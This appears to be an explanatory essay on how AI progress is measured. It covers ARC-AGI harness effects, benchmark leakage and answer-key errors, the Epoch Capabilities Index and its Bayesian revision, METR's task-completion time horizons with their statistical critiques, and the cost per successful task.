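The software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's actions is called a harness. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The adapted one, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's results on the two were very different:

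| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard harness, reasoning effort changed the score by as much as 45 points, although a little reasoning scored lower than none. On the adapter, every setting scored so close to the ceiling that effort made almost no difference. The harness also affects how much the next model seems to have improved. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the best score rose by 7.6 points on the standard harness and by 0.1 on the adapter.

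This difference had already caused a dispute. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup. ARC Prize replied that provider-specific settings would make comparisons unfair. Since testing GPT-6 Astra, it has reported and labeled both results. This seems right, because comparing models requires a common interface, but customers want to know what the product can do with its normal features on.

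Zeng and colleagues went further, using a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games with the harness and 13.33 percent without it. Part of the gain came from rerunning the games that had gone badly, this time at a higher reasoning setting, and keeping the better result. Still, the score rose by about 82 percentage points without anyone training a new model. Anyone plotting such scores has to decide whether the line represents models or complete systems, and do so consistently.

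### Leaked and faulty questions

A model can also score well because the test was in its training data. This may happen if the questions and answers are on the web, and the model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. ARC Prize therefore reports leading scores only on tasks it has not published. However, outsiders cannot check unpublished tasks for mistakes, and the tasks are hard to keep secret when testing a commercial model because they have to pass through the company's servers.

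Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the score that a perfect model would get. If the official answers to six of 100 questions are wrong, a perfect model would score 94, and a chart would show progress stopping there. A model that scored 97 would have to match at least three of the wrong answers, which suggests leaked answers more than skill. Ho, Denain and colleagues note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that some widely used benchmarks have high error rates. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Stewart introduces an Epoch AI initiative to audit benchmarks.

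### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

No single benchmark covers the whole distance from GPT-4's predecessors to current models, but several that overlap can. Ho and colleagues turned this idea into the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. They describe every benchmark score with one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50 percent. The function σ is an S-shaped logistic curve that keeps expected scores between 0 and 100 percent and flattens out near both limits. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise around the middle of the curve. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep curve, because a model that can solve one of them can solve most of the others.

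Nobody observes C, D or α directly. A computer searches for the values that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once. Here is an invented example with three models and two benchmarks, in which nobody has given model Z the easy benchmark:

| Invented model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 12% |
| Y | 88% | 50% |
| Z | not tested | 88% |

The first step is to convert each score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns the S-curve into a straight line: log-odds = α(C − D). The log-odds are about 1 and −2 for X, 2 and 0 for Y, and 2 for Z on the hard benchmark.

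To fix the scale, we give the easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. X's capability is then 1 and Y's is 2. Going from X to Y raises the log-odds by 1 on the easy benchmark and by 2 on the hard one, so the hard benchmark's slope is 2. Y scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark, so its difficulty equals Y's capability, 2. Z has log-odds of 2 on the hard benchmark. Dividing by the slope puts Z's capability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, at 3.

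X and Z can now be compared, although the only benchmark they were both tested on is the one on which X did badly. The fit also predicts that Z would score 95 percent on the easy benchmark. The three models are evenly spaced on the new scale, whereas on the easy benchmark alone Y scores 15 points higher than X, and Z would score only 7 points higher than Y.

Real scores never agree this neatly, so Ho and colleagues looked for the values that made the squared errors small. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The calculation did not use release dates or training compute, so the upward trend they found over time does not come from assuming that newer or larger models are better. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explained 81 percent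 of the variation on average.

### What a point on the index means

The starting point in the example was arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would not change any predicted score. Neither would multiplying capabilities and difficulties by ten and dividing the slopes by ten. Multiplying first and then adding puts X, Y and Z at 110, 120 and 130. Z was "three times as capable" as X on the first scale but is 18 percent "more capable" on this one, although the test results are the same.

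The ratio between real models' scores also depends on how the scale is set. Ho and colleagues set a language benchmark called WinoGrande to a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a ratio of 1.66. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, which puts GPT-4 at about 126 and reduces the ratio to 1.19. Neither ratio is meaningful, so these scores can't support a claim that one model is "twice as capable" as another.

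Gaps between scores are more useful because their relative sizes stay the same when the zero or the unit changes. For example, Y is halfway between X and Z on both scales. Epoch AI accordingly says that the ECI is linear and that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it.

But this equality depends on the choice of curve. If we replace each capability C in the example with x = e^C and each difficulty D with d = e^D, the formula becomes score = x^α/(x^α + d^α), and every predicted score stays the same. The three models are now at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second gap is almost three times the first. Because both versions predict the same scores, no benchmark result could show which spacing is right. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection by comparing the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same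 increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not increase linearly with ECI points. When it launched the index, for example, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of software tasks a model could finish. Linear growth on the ECI can therefore accompany exponential growth on another measure.

One way to make a point more concrete is to convert it back into expected scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* does this for two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

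| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a model's score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, but only 13 for ARC-AGI. The best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the rise takes two and a half years on WeirdML and less than a year on ARC-AGI. When scores rise steeply with ECI, as on ARC-AGI, a benchmark separates similar models well but saturates quickly.

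The curve also explains why scores near the ceiling give only a rough estimate of a model's capability. In the simplified version of the index in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier puts a model at 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95 percent puts it at 176 ± 4. A logistic curve is about a fifth as steep at 95 percent as at 50, so the same noise in the score produces about five times as much uncertainty in the capability estimate.

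### The Bayesian revision and the current scores

In November 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) changed how Epoch AI estimates the index. It kept the logistic formula but replaced the single best-fitting set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes with thousands of plausible sets, in which more probable values appear more often. A model's ECI is now its average across these sets, and the published interval covers the middle 90 percent. The new method also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so erratic benchmarks have less influence.

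This makes it possible to compare two models directly by counting how often one comes out ahead of the other. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 72 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A chart of the scores alone would show Astra above both models, but not that its lead over Opus 5.5 is much less certain.

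Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about 1 point on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are still fixed at 130 and 150, so their scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

The revision introduced a new arbitrary choice. The probability distribution that Epoch AI uses for scores cannot handle exactly 0 or 100 percent, so Epoch replaces them with 0.1 and 99.9 percent. Tim H (2026) objects to this in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The cutoff could matter because, on the curve for a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9 percent corresponds to a capability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99 percent to one about 44 points above. A perfect score is evidence only that a model is well above the benchmark's difficulty, but the choice of cutoff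 turns that into a particular number. Other results limit its effect on the estimate, but the problem will grow if the best models keep getting perfect scores.

Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record as of November 2026 with a score of 174, up from the previous high of 169 by GPT-6 Astra. The 5-point gap is a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On the curves in the table above, the two models' expected scores are 91 and 87 percent on WeirdML, and both are above 99 percent on ARC-AGI. Almost all the evidence for the gap therefore has to come from harder benchmarks.

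Scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in September and 169 in November. Anyone plotting a trajectory should take all the scores from one version of the index rather than add each new model's score as it is announced.

### How the choice of benchmarks shapes the index

In this method, capability is whatever makes a model score well on the benchmarks in the collection. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It leaves out benchmarks that rank models by head-to-head contests, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues thought their own set probably leaned toward areas such as math and reasoning.

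The choice of benchmarks can affect which model ranks first because companies specialize in different areas. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a general score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page listing his publications. Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone, while Astra's 170 in math was a record. Epoch AI puts the specialized indexes on the same scale as the general one, so the scores are comparable. A collection with more programming and less math could have put Fable 5.1 first. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives each model four scores instead of one.

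The way testers group questions into benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that their method counts a benchmark twice if someone splits it into two similar halves, even though the split adds no new questions. The original method used each benchmark's average score rather than results on individual questions, so it could not detect that the halves belonged together.

The newest benchmarks cause a different problem. People usually write them because current models have mastered the old ones, so at first nearly every score is close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks because too few models do well on them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* puts more weight on the fact that benchmarks are written in response to existing models, and suggests that this could produce apparent changes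 in the pace of progress.

Developers influence the index too, since they decide which results to publish and can train their models with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective publication by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report results good or bad. It has less protection against training aimed at benchmarks. It cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than makers of closed models. If so, the index understates how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

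Broad claims seem to depend less on the choice of index than close rankings do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, used the ECI to compare the models in those papers with the best available. It repeated the analysis with two other scales, one based on users' votes between pairs of answers and one compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. Two of its main results kept the same direction on both scales, although the Artificial Analysis scale covered only 55 percent of the papers.

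### Scores and indexes on the six tests

Engineers use benchmarks to guide their work, as OpenAI's objection to its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests. That makes benchmarks part of what counts as success within the paradigm, but it also encourages developers to raise the score without improving much else. Few engineers can design toward the ECI itself, which they influence only through the benchmarks it includes.

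Users value a score more when the test resembles their work. Someone who needs a program fixed will learn more from a software engineering benchmark than from a colored-grid puzzle, and more from either than from a loss in bits per byte. The Epoch Capabilities Index is harder to interpret. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialized model can get a low score on it despite being very capable in its own field.

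The ECI is far better for comparing models across generations than any of its component benchmarks. A chart of ARC-AGI scores has to start over with each version of the benchmark, while the ECI can place LLaMA-65B and Claude Fable 5.2 on the same axis. The comparison depends on a chain of models tested on both older and newer benchmarks, and it is less reliable where few models were tested on both.

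A model that scores 80 percent on a math benchmark answers twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 40 percent, but that doesn't mean it is twice as good at math. ECI scores can rank models and, if one accepts the logistic curve, show how large the gaps between them are, but they can't support a claim that capability doubled.

Scores on a single benchmark usually approach the maximum within a few years. The ECI has no maximum, but its estimates for the most capable models are only as reliable as the hardest benchmarks it includes, so researchers have to keep writing harder ones.

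ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run next to its score. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's best result was also its cheapest, at about $26,000, while the run with no reasoning cost almost $50,000. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method for the ECI omits speed and price, so a model that matched Fable 5.2 at a hundredth of the cost would get the same score of 174.

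## Measuring progress by the length of task an AI can finish

A score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little to someone who doesn't know how other models scored. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. An AI with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours.

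The horizon uses human working time to measure how difficult a task is, and the AI's own running time doesn't affect it. An agent could take ten minutes or two days over a two-hour task and have the same horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for two hours.

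### From a set of tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a program for testing trading strategies for a graphics chip so that it runs thirty times faster.

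METR counts work as a single task only if people could not easily divide it among themselves. A thousand separate one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task because each repair exposes problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier work.

METR then hires professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, and times them on the tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in 20 minutes and another in 80, the length is 40 minutes. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and the other 272 did not count toward task length. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks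 for which they had no human time.

METR then runs each AI on every task several times, about eight in the original study, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. When a task produces a score rather than a right or wrong answer, METR sets a pass mark at the human level. For seven difficult machine learning tasks, the pass mark was the average score people reached after seven to nine hours.

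The results for each AI go into a logistic regression, which fits the formula

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

where p is the probability of success and t is the task's length in human time. The left side is the log-odds of success, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. A computer finds the h and β that best match the AI's successes and failures. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the probability is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task becomes twice as long. Kwa and colleagues gave less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones, so that many variations on one problem would not dominate the result.

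METR uses the same S-shaped curve as Epoch AI, but it measures a task's difficulty by the time people needed to finish it, while Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the AIs' own scores. Outsiders can understand METR's unit, but the method depends on human time being a good guide to what is difficult for an AI.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR does not use the release dates to estimate the horizons.

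At its 50 percent horizon, a model can consistently succeed on some tasks and consistently fail on others. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is roughly GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance of success on every attempt, fewer than one task in 60 would have produced six successes in six attempts.

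### From 50 percent to 80 percent

Few employers would be satisfied with work that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80 percent horizon. It does not report a 99 percent horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The formula converts the horizon at one success rate into the horizon at another. An 80 percent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. If the fitted log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, they reach 1.39 when the task is 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, doublings shorter than the 50 percent horizon. Since 2 to the power of 2.3 is about 5, the 80 percent horizon is about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon.

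Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time that the task contains. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50 percent horizon is its half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h)

On this curve, the 80 percent horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50 percent horizon, or about a third of it rather than a fifth. As a rough check, an AI with an 80 percent chance of finishing each of three jobs in a row has a 0.8³, or 51 percent, chance of finishing all three.

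Here are both curves for an invented agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours:

| Human time for the task | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% | 93% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 87% |
| 5 hours | 65% | 71% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 23% | 6% |

The curves differ in how doubling a task's length changes the chance of success. On the logistic curve, doubling multiplies the odds of success by a fixed number, 0.55 in this example. On Ord's curve, it squares the probability, because the agent has to get through the same amount of work twice without failing. His curve is therefore higher for tasks shorter than the horizon and lower for longer ones. The gap is large when high reliability is required, and this agent's 99 percent horizon would be about three minutes on the logistic curve and nearly nine on Ord's.

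Ord's curve has only one adjustable number, so the ratio between the horizons at any two success rates is the same for every AI. The 80 percent horizon, for example, is always about a third of the 50 percent horizon. The slope of METR's curve can vary, and a slope of about 0.85 would give the same ratio. Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, which looks like evidence for a shallower curve than Ord's.

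But those 80 percent figures came from the logistic curve itself. METR (2026) acknowledged in a note on the method's limitations that a curve with two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately. Better performance on hard tasks can lower the 80 percent horizon. Failures on trivial tasks also have a large effect, because the curve gives them almost no probability unless its slope is shallow. In a later analysis of its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

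The same analysis tried eleven alternative methods and tested most of them on how well they predicted an AI's results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all AIs predicted best, and a Weibull curve did nearly as well. The Weibull curve lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task gets longer, and it becomes Ord's curve when the rate is constant. These results favor METR's general approach, with a shared slope, over a strictly constant failure rate, but they leave the true ratio between the 80 and 50 percent horizons uncertain.

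The failure rate could still be constant within individual tasks. Ord points out that if some tasks have a higher failure rate per minute than others, their combined success rate falls more slowly with task length than any single constant rate would predict. GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others, which suggests that such differences are large. Ord also noticed that people's success rate fell more slowly than a constant rate would imply. It was about 50 percent at an hour and a half and still above 20 percent at twelve hours, compared with the 6 percent a constant rate would predict. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the slower fall may come from combining people of different ability.

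Changing the success threshold mainly shifts the trend line rather than changing its steepness. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days at a 50 percent success rate and every 204 days at 80 percent. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the 80 percent horizon reaches a given task length about 11 months after the 50 percent horizon on Ord's curve, and about 16 months after it on a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6.

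### Results from 2025 to November 2026

The original study covered models from GPT-2, released in 2019 with a 50 percent horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. That interval was narrow compared with those for individual models because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon but barely change the slope of the trend line.

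In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228 tasks. It more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. The rest were estimates. Horizons for the models tested on both versions changed as follows, in minutes, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
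|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Each new estimate falls inside the old interval, except GPT-4's, which falls just below it. But the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend line steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the yearly increase from tenfold to seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days, but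 METR reused the oldest models' original horizons instead of retesting them.

METR also changed the software in which the agents work. On the original tasks, this change alone lowered o3's estimate from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. Both differences are well within the confidence intervals and partly due to chance, but o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. A time horizon, like an ARC-AGI score, therefore measures a model together with the software it works in.

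The next models were nearly too capable for the tasks to measure. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks of that prediction, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit was more than twice the length of the longest task, 30 hours, so the data could hardly rule out a very long horizon.

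Because there are so few long tasks, a few results can change a model's measured horizon a lot. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, it began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

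Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new set that includes much longer tasks than the old one. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, in the updated results, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, although models still do worse than people on work that requires judgment.

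A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, multiplies the horizon by about ten each year. It is much shorter than the original seven months but longer than the 89 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2024, so it doesn't show by itself that growth became faster during 2026. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the new rate holds, AI would get there much sooner, because a model at 40 hours is about two doublings away, which would take seven or eight months.

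### Equal multiples are not equal gains

On METR's chart, an increase in task length from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether the two increases are equally hard for an AI. They reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1.

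METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a given AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a curve that could rise at varying rates but never fall, and that had the same shape for every AI. In their fuller version, each task also had its own difficulty, which could differ from what its length suggested. Overall, their curves predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's original method and the logistic curve with a shared slope did.

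The fitted curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Within the flat range, a task that takes people ten times as long is barely harder for an AI. A small improvement in ability is therefore enough to raise an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement.

METR estimates that the time horizon doubled about four times between the November 2023 version of GPT-4, at 3.6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes. Three of those doublings took place below 30 minutes, mostly in the range where a doubling requires little extra ability. Part of the rapid growth in that period may therefore come from using human time as the scale. Today's best models are far above that range, so their doublings are probably easier to compare with one another than with those of 2024.

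Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They recommend publishing the horizons together with the curve that converts human time into difficulty, especially when testers add longer tasks. A curve fitted to tasks of up to 30 hours cannot show whether a task that takes two working weeks is much harder than one that takes a single week, or about as hard.

### Errors in the human times

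Nguyen and Fithian note that experts estimated the length of 29 percent of the tasks because METR had no usable human time for them. METR's analysis of its modeling assumptions suggests that 80 percent of measured human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of the experts' estimates come within a factor of four.

Such errors can inflate the horizons of the best models. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high, just as the highest scores on an exam include some lucky ones, and an AI that solves these tasks gets credit for more human work than it has done. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times with no error. This suggested that correcting the errors could lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by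 about 30 percent, though any reduction from 0 to 60 percent was plausible. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15 percent.

METR treats each task's length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post from late November, instead included the uncertainty in human completion times throughout the calculation. It accounted for the small number of attempts at each task, the people who failed, and the tasks whose length was only estimated.

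Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. This makes sense because METR's average includes only people who finished, and a person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent. The largest effect, a factor of 2.3 up or down, came from supposing that all the times were wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another.

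The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. If every recorded time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is also 2.3 times too long, and the line on the logarithmic chart shifts without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate an error of that size would change the date AI reached a given horizon by a little over four months.

An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which we cannot check with the public data. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than the people who did the easy tasks would have needed. Measured against those people, recent models would have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

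These results make the doubling time safer to quote than any one model's horizon, but only for the kinds of tasks METR uses. ErnestScribbler changed the times but kept the same tasks, whereas replacing and adding tasks in January shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

### Whose hours, and at what work

The length of a task also depends on who does it. On a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The AIs' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A model with a two-hour horizon based on contractors' times could therefore have a horizon of only 7 to 24 minutes based on maintainers' times. METR suggests thinking of its two-hour tasks as work that a new employee or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could finish in two hours.

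The choice of people can also affect the doubling time. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to widely used open-source programs, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. On their own tasks, the doubling time for models from the same period was 143 days. The benchmark's creators had estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who already knew the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates were too low mainly for the easier repairs, which would make weaker models' horizons look too short and exaggerate the growth from weaker to stronger models.

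METR has also compared different kinds of work, and found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons at any given time. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the gap were two orders of magnitude, an AI with a ten-hour horizon in software would have a six-minute horizon in the other domain. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the second would take about two years to reach ten hours. Ord gives examples from both ends of the range. AIs fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, but easily do routine calculations that would take people a very long time.

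The similar growth rates across benchmarks are evidence that the trend does not come from an error peculiar to METR's tasks. But a critic of METR's chart, writing in Transformer, argued that the other benchmarks share many of its weaknesses: many of their human times are guesses by the people who labeled the tasks, the tasks are similarly artificial, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of benchmarks suggests. It seems reasonable to conclude that horizons are growing quickly in many areas, but not to apply METR's figure in hours to work that METR has not tested.

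### The time horizon on the six tests

Time horizons began as an outside group's measure of AI, but developers now use them too. OpenAI and Google have published horizons for work inside their own companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80 percent horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. Engineers still mostly use losses, pass rates and benchmark scores in their daily work, which they can compute much faster than time horizons. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model.

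Users can interpret a horizon more easily than a point on a capability index, but the relevant horizon depends on the reliability they need. A 50 percent chance of success may be enough if they can easily check the result. Otherwise, they may need a horizon at 99 percent, which METR does not measure.

The time horizon covers a very wide range of models, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about a week for GPT-6 Astra, but no single set of tasks spans that range. METR has had to add longer tasks as models improved, and the January revision shows that new tasks can both extend the trend line and change its slope.

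Hours have a true zero, so one model's horizon can meaningfully be called twice as long as another's. This is an advantage over the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose ratios are meaningless. But a model with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as capable, and Nguyen and Fithian's flat range shows that one doubling of the horizon can represent a very different gain in ability from another.

The scale has no upper limit, but measuring its upper part takes many hours of skilled work. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a task that takes a 40-hour week requires about 160 hours. Sixteen such tasks would take about as many hours as all the human attempts in the original study. Testers therefore have a strong reason to rely on estimates for the longest tasks, which is the range the best models' horizons have now reached.

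METR's chart does not show the resources used to produce each point. Every attempt has a limit on tokens and time, and METR checks that the limit was high enough for the model to do well, but the horizon does not account for the attempt's cost. An agent that uses $2,000 of compute to do $200 worth of an engineer's work gets the same credit as one that uses $2.

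## Measuring progress by cost per task

An employer choosing between an AI agent and an engineer needs to know what a finished piece of work will cost. Cross-entropy loss, benchmark scores and time horizons don't measure this. People often disagree about whether AI is rapidly getting cheaper or more expensive because they are measuring different quantities.

### Four quantities called the cost of AI

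The price per token, which is what a company charges for each token a model reads or writes, changes little once a model is on sale. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices and found that the price of a given model fell by about 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Over the same period, the average price of the benchmarked models on sale rose by about 7 percent a year.

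The fixed-performance price is the lowest price for reaching a given level of performance, such as scoring 75 percent on a science exam. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of doing a task with whichever model scored highest at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over roughly the same period.

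The cost per success also includes failed attempts and checking, and whether it is rising or falling is the hardest to establish. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses a similar measure that excludes checking. Gundlach and colleagues quote its finding that this cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of math problems and 3.2 on another. They also leave out the time people spend checking answers.

### What one correct result costs

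An agent that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, so

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Here are two invented agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $4 | $12 |
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Cost per success, free checking | $8 | $13.33 |
| Cost per success, $10 checks | $28 | $24.44 |

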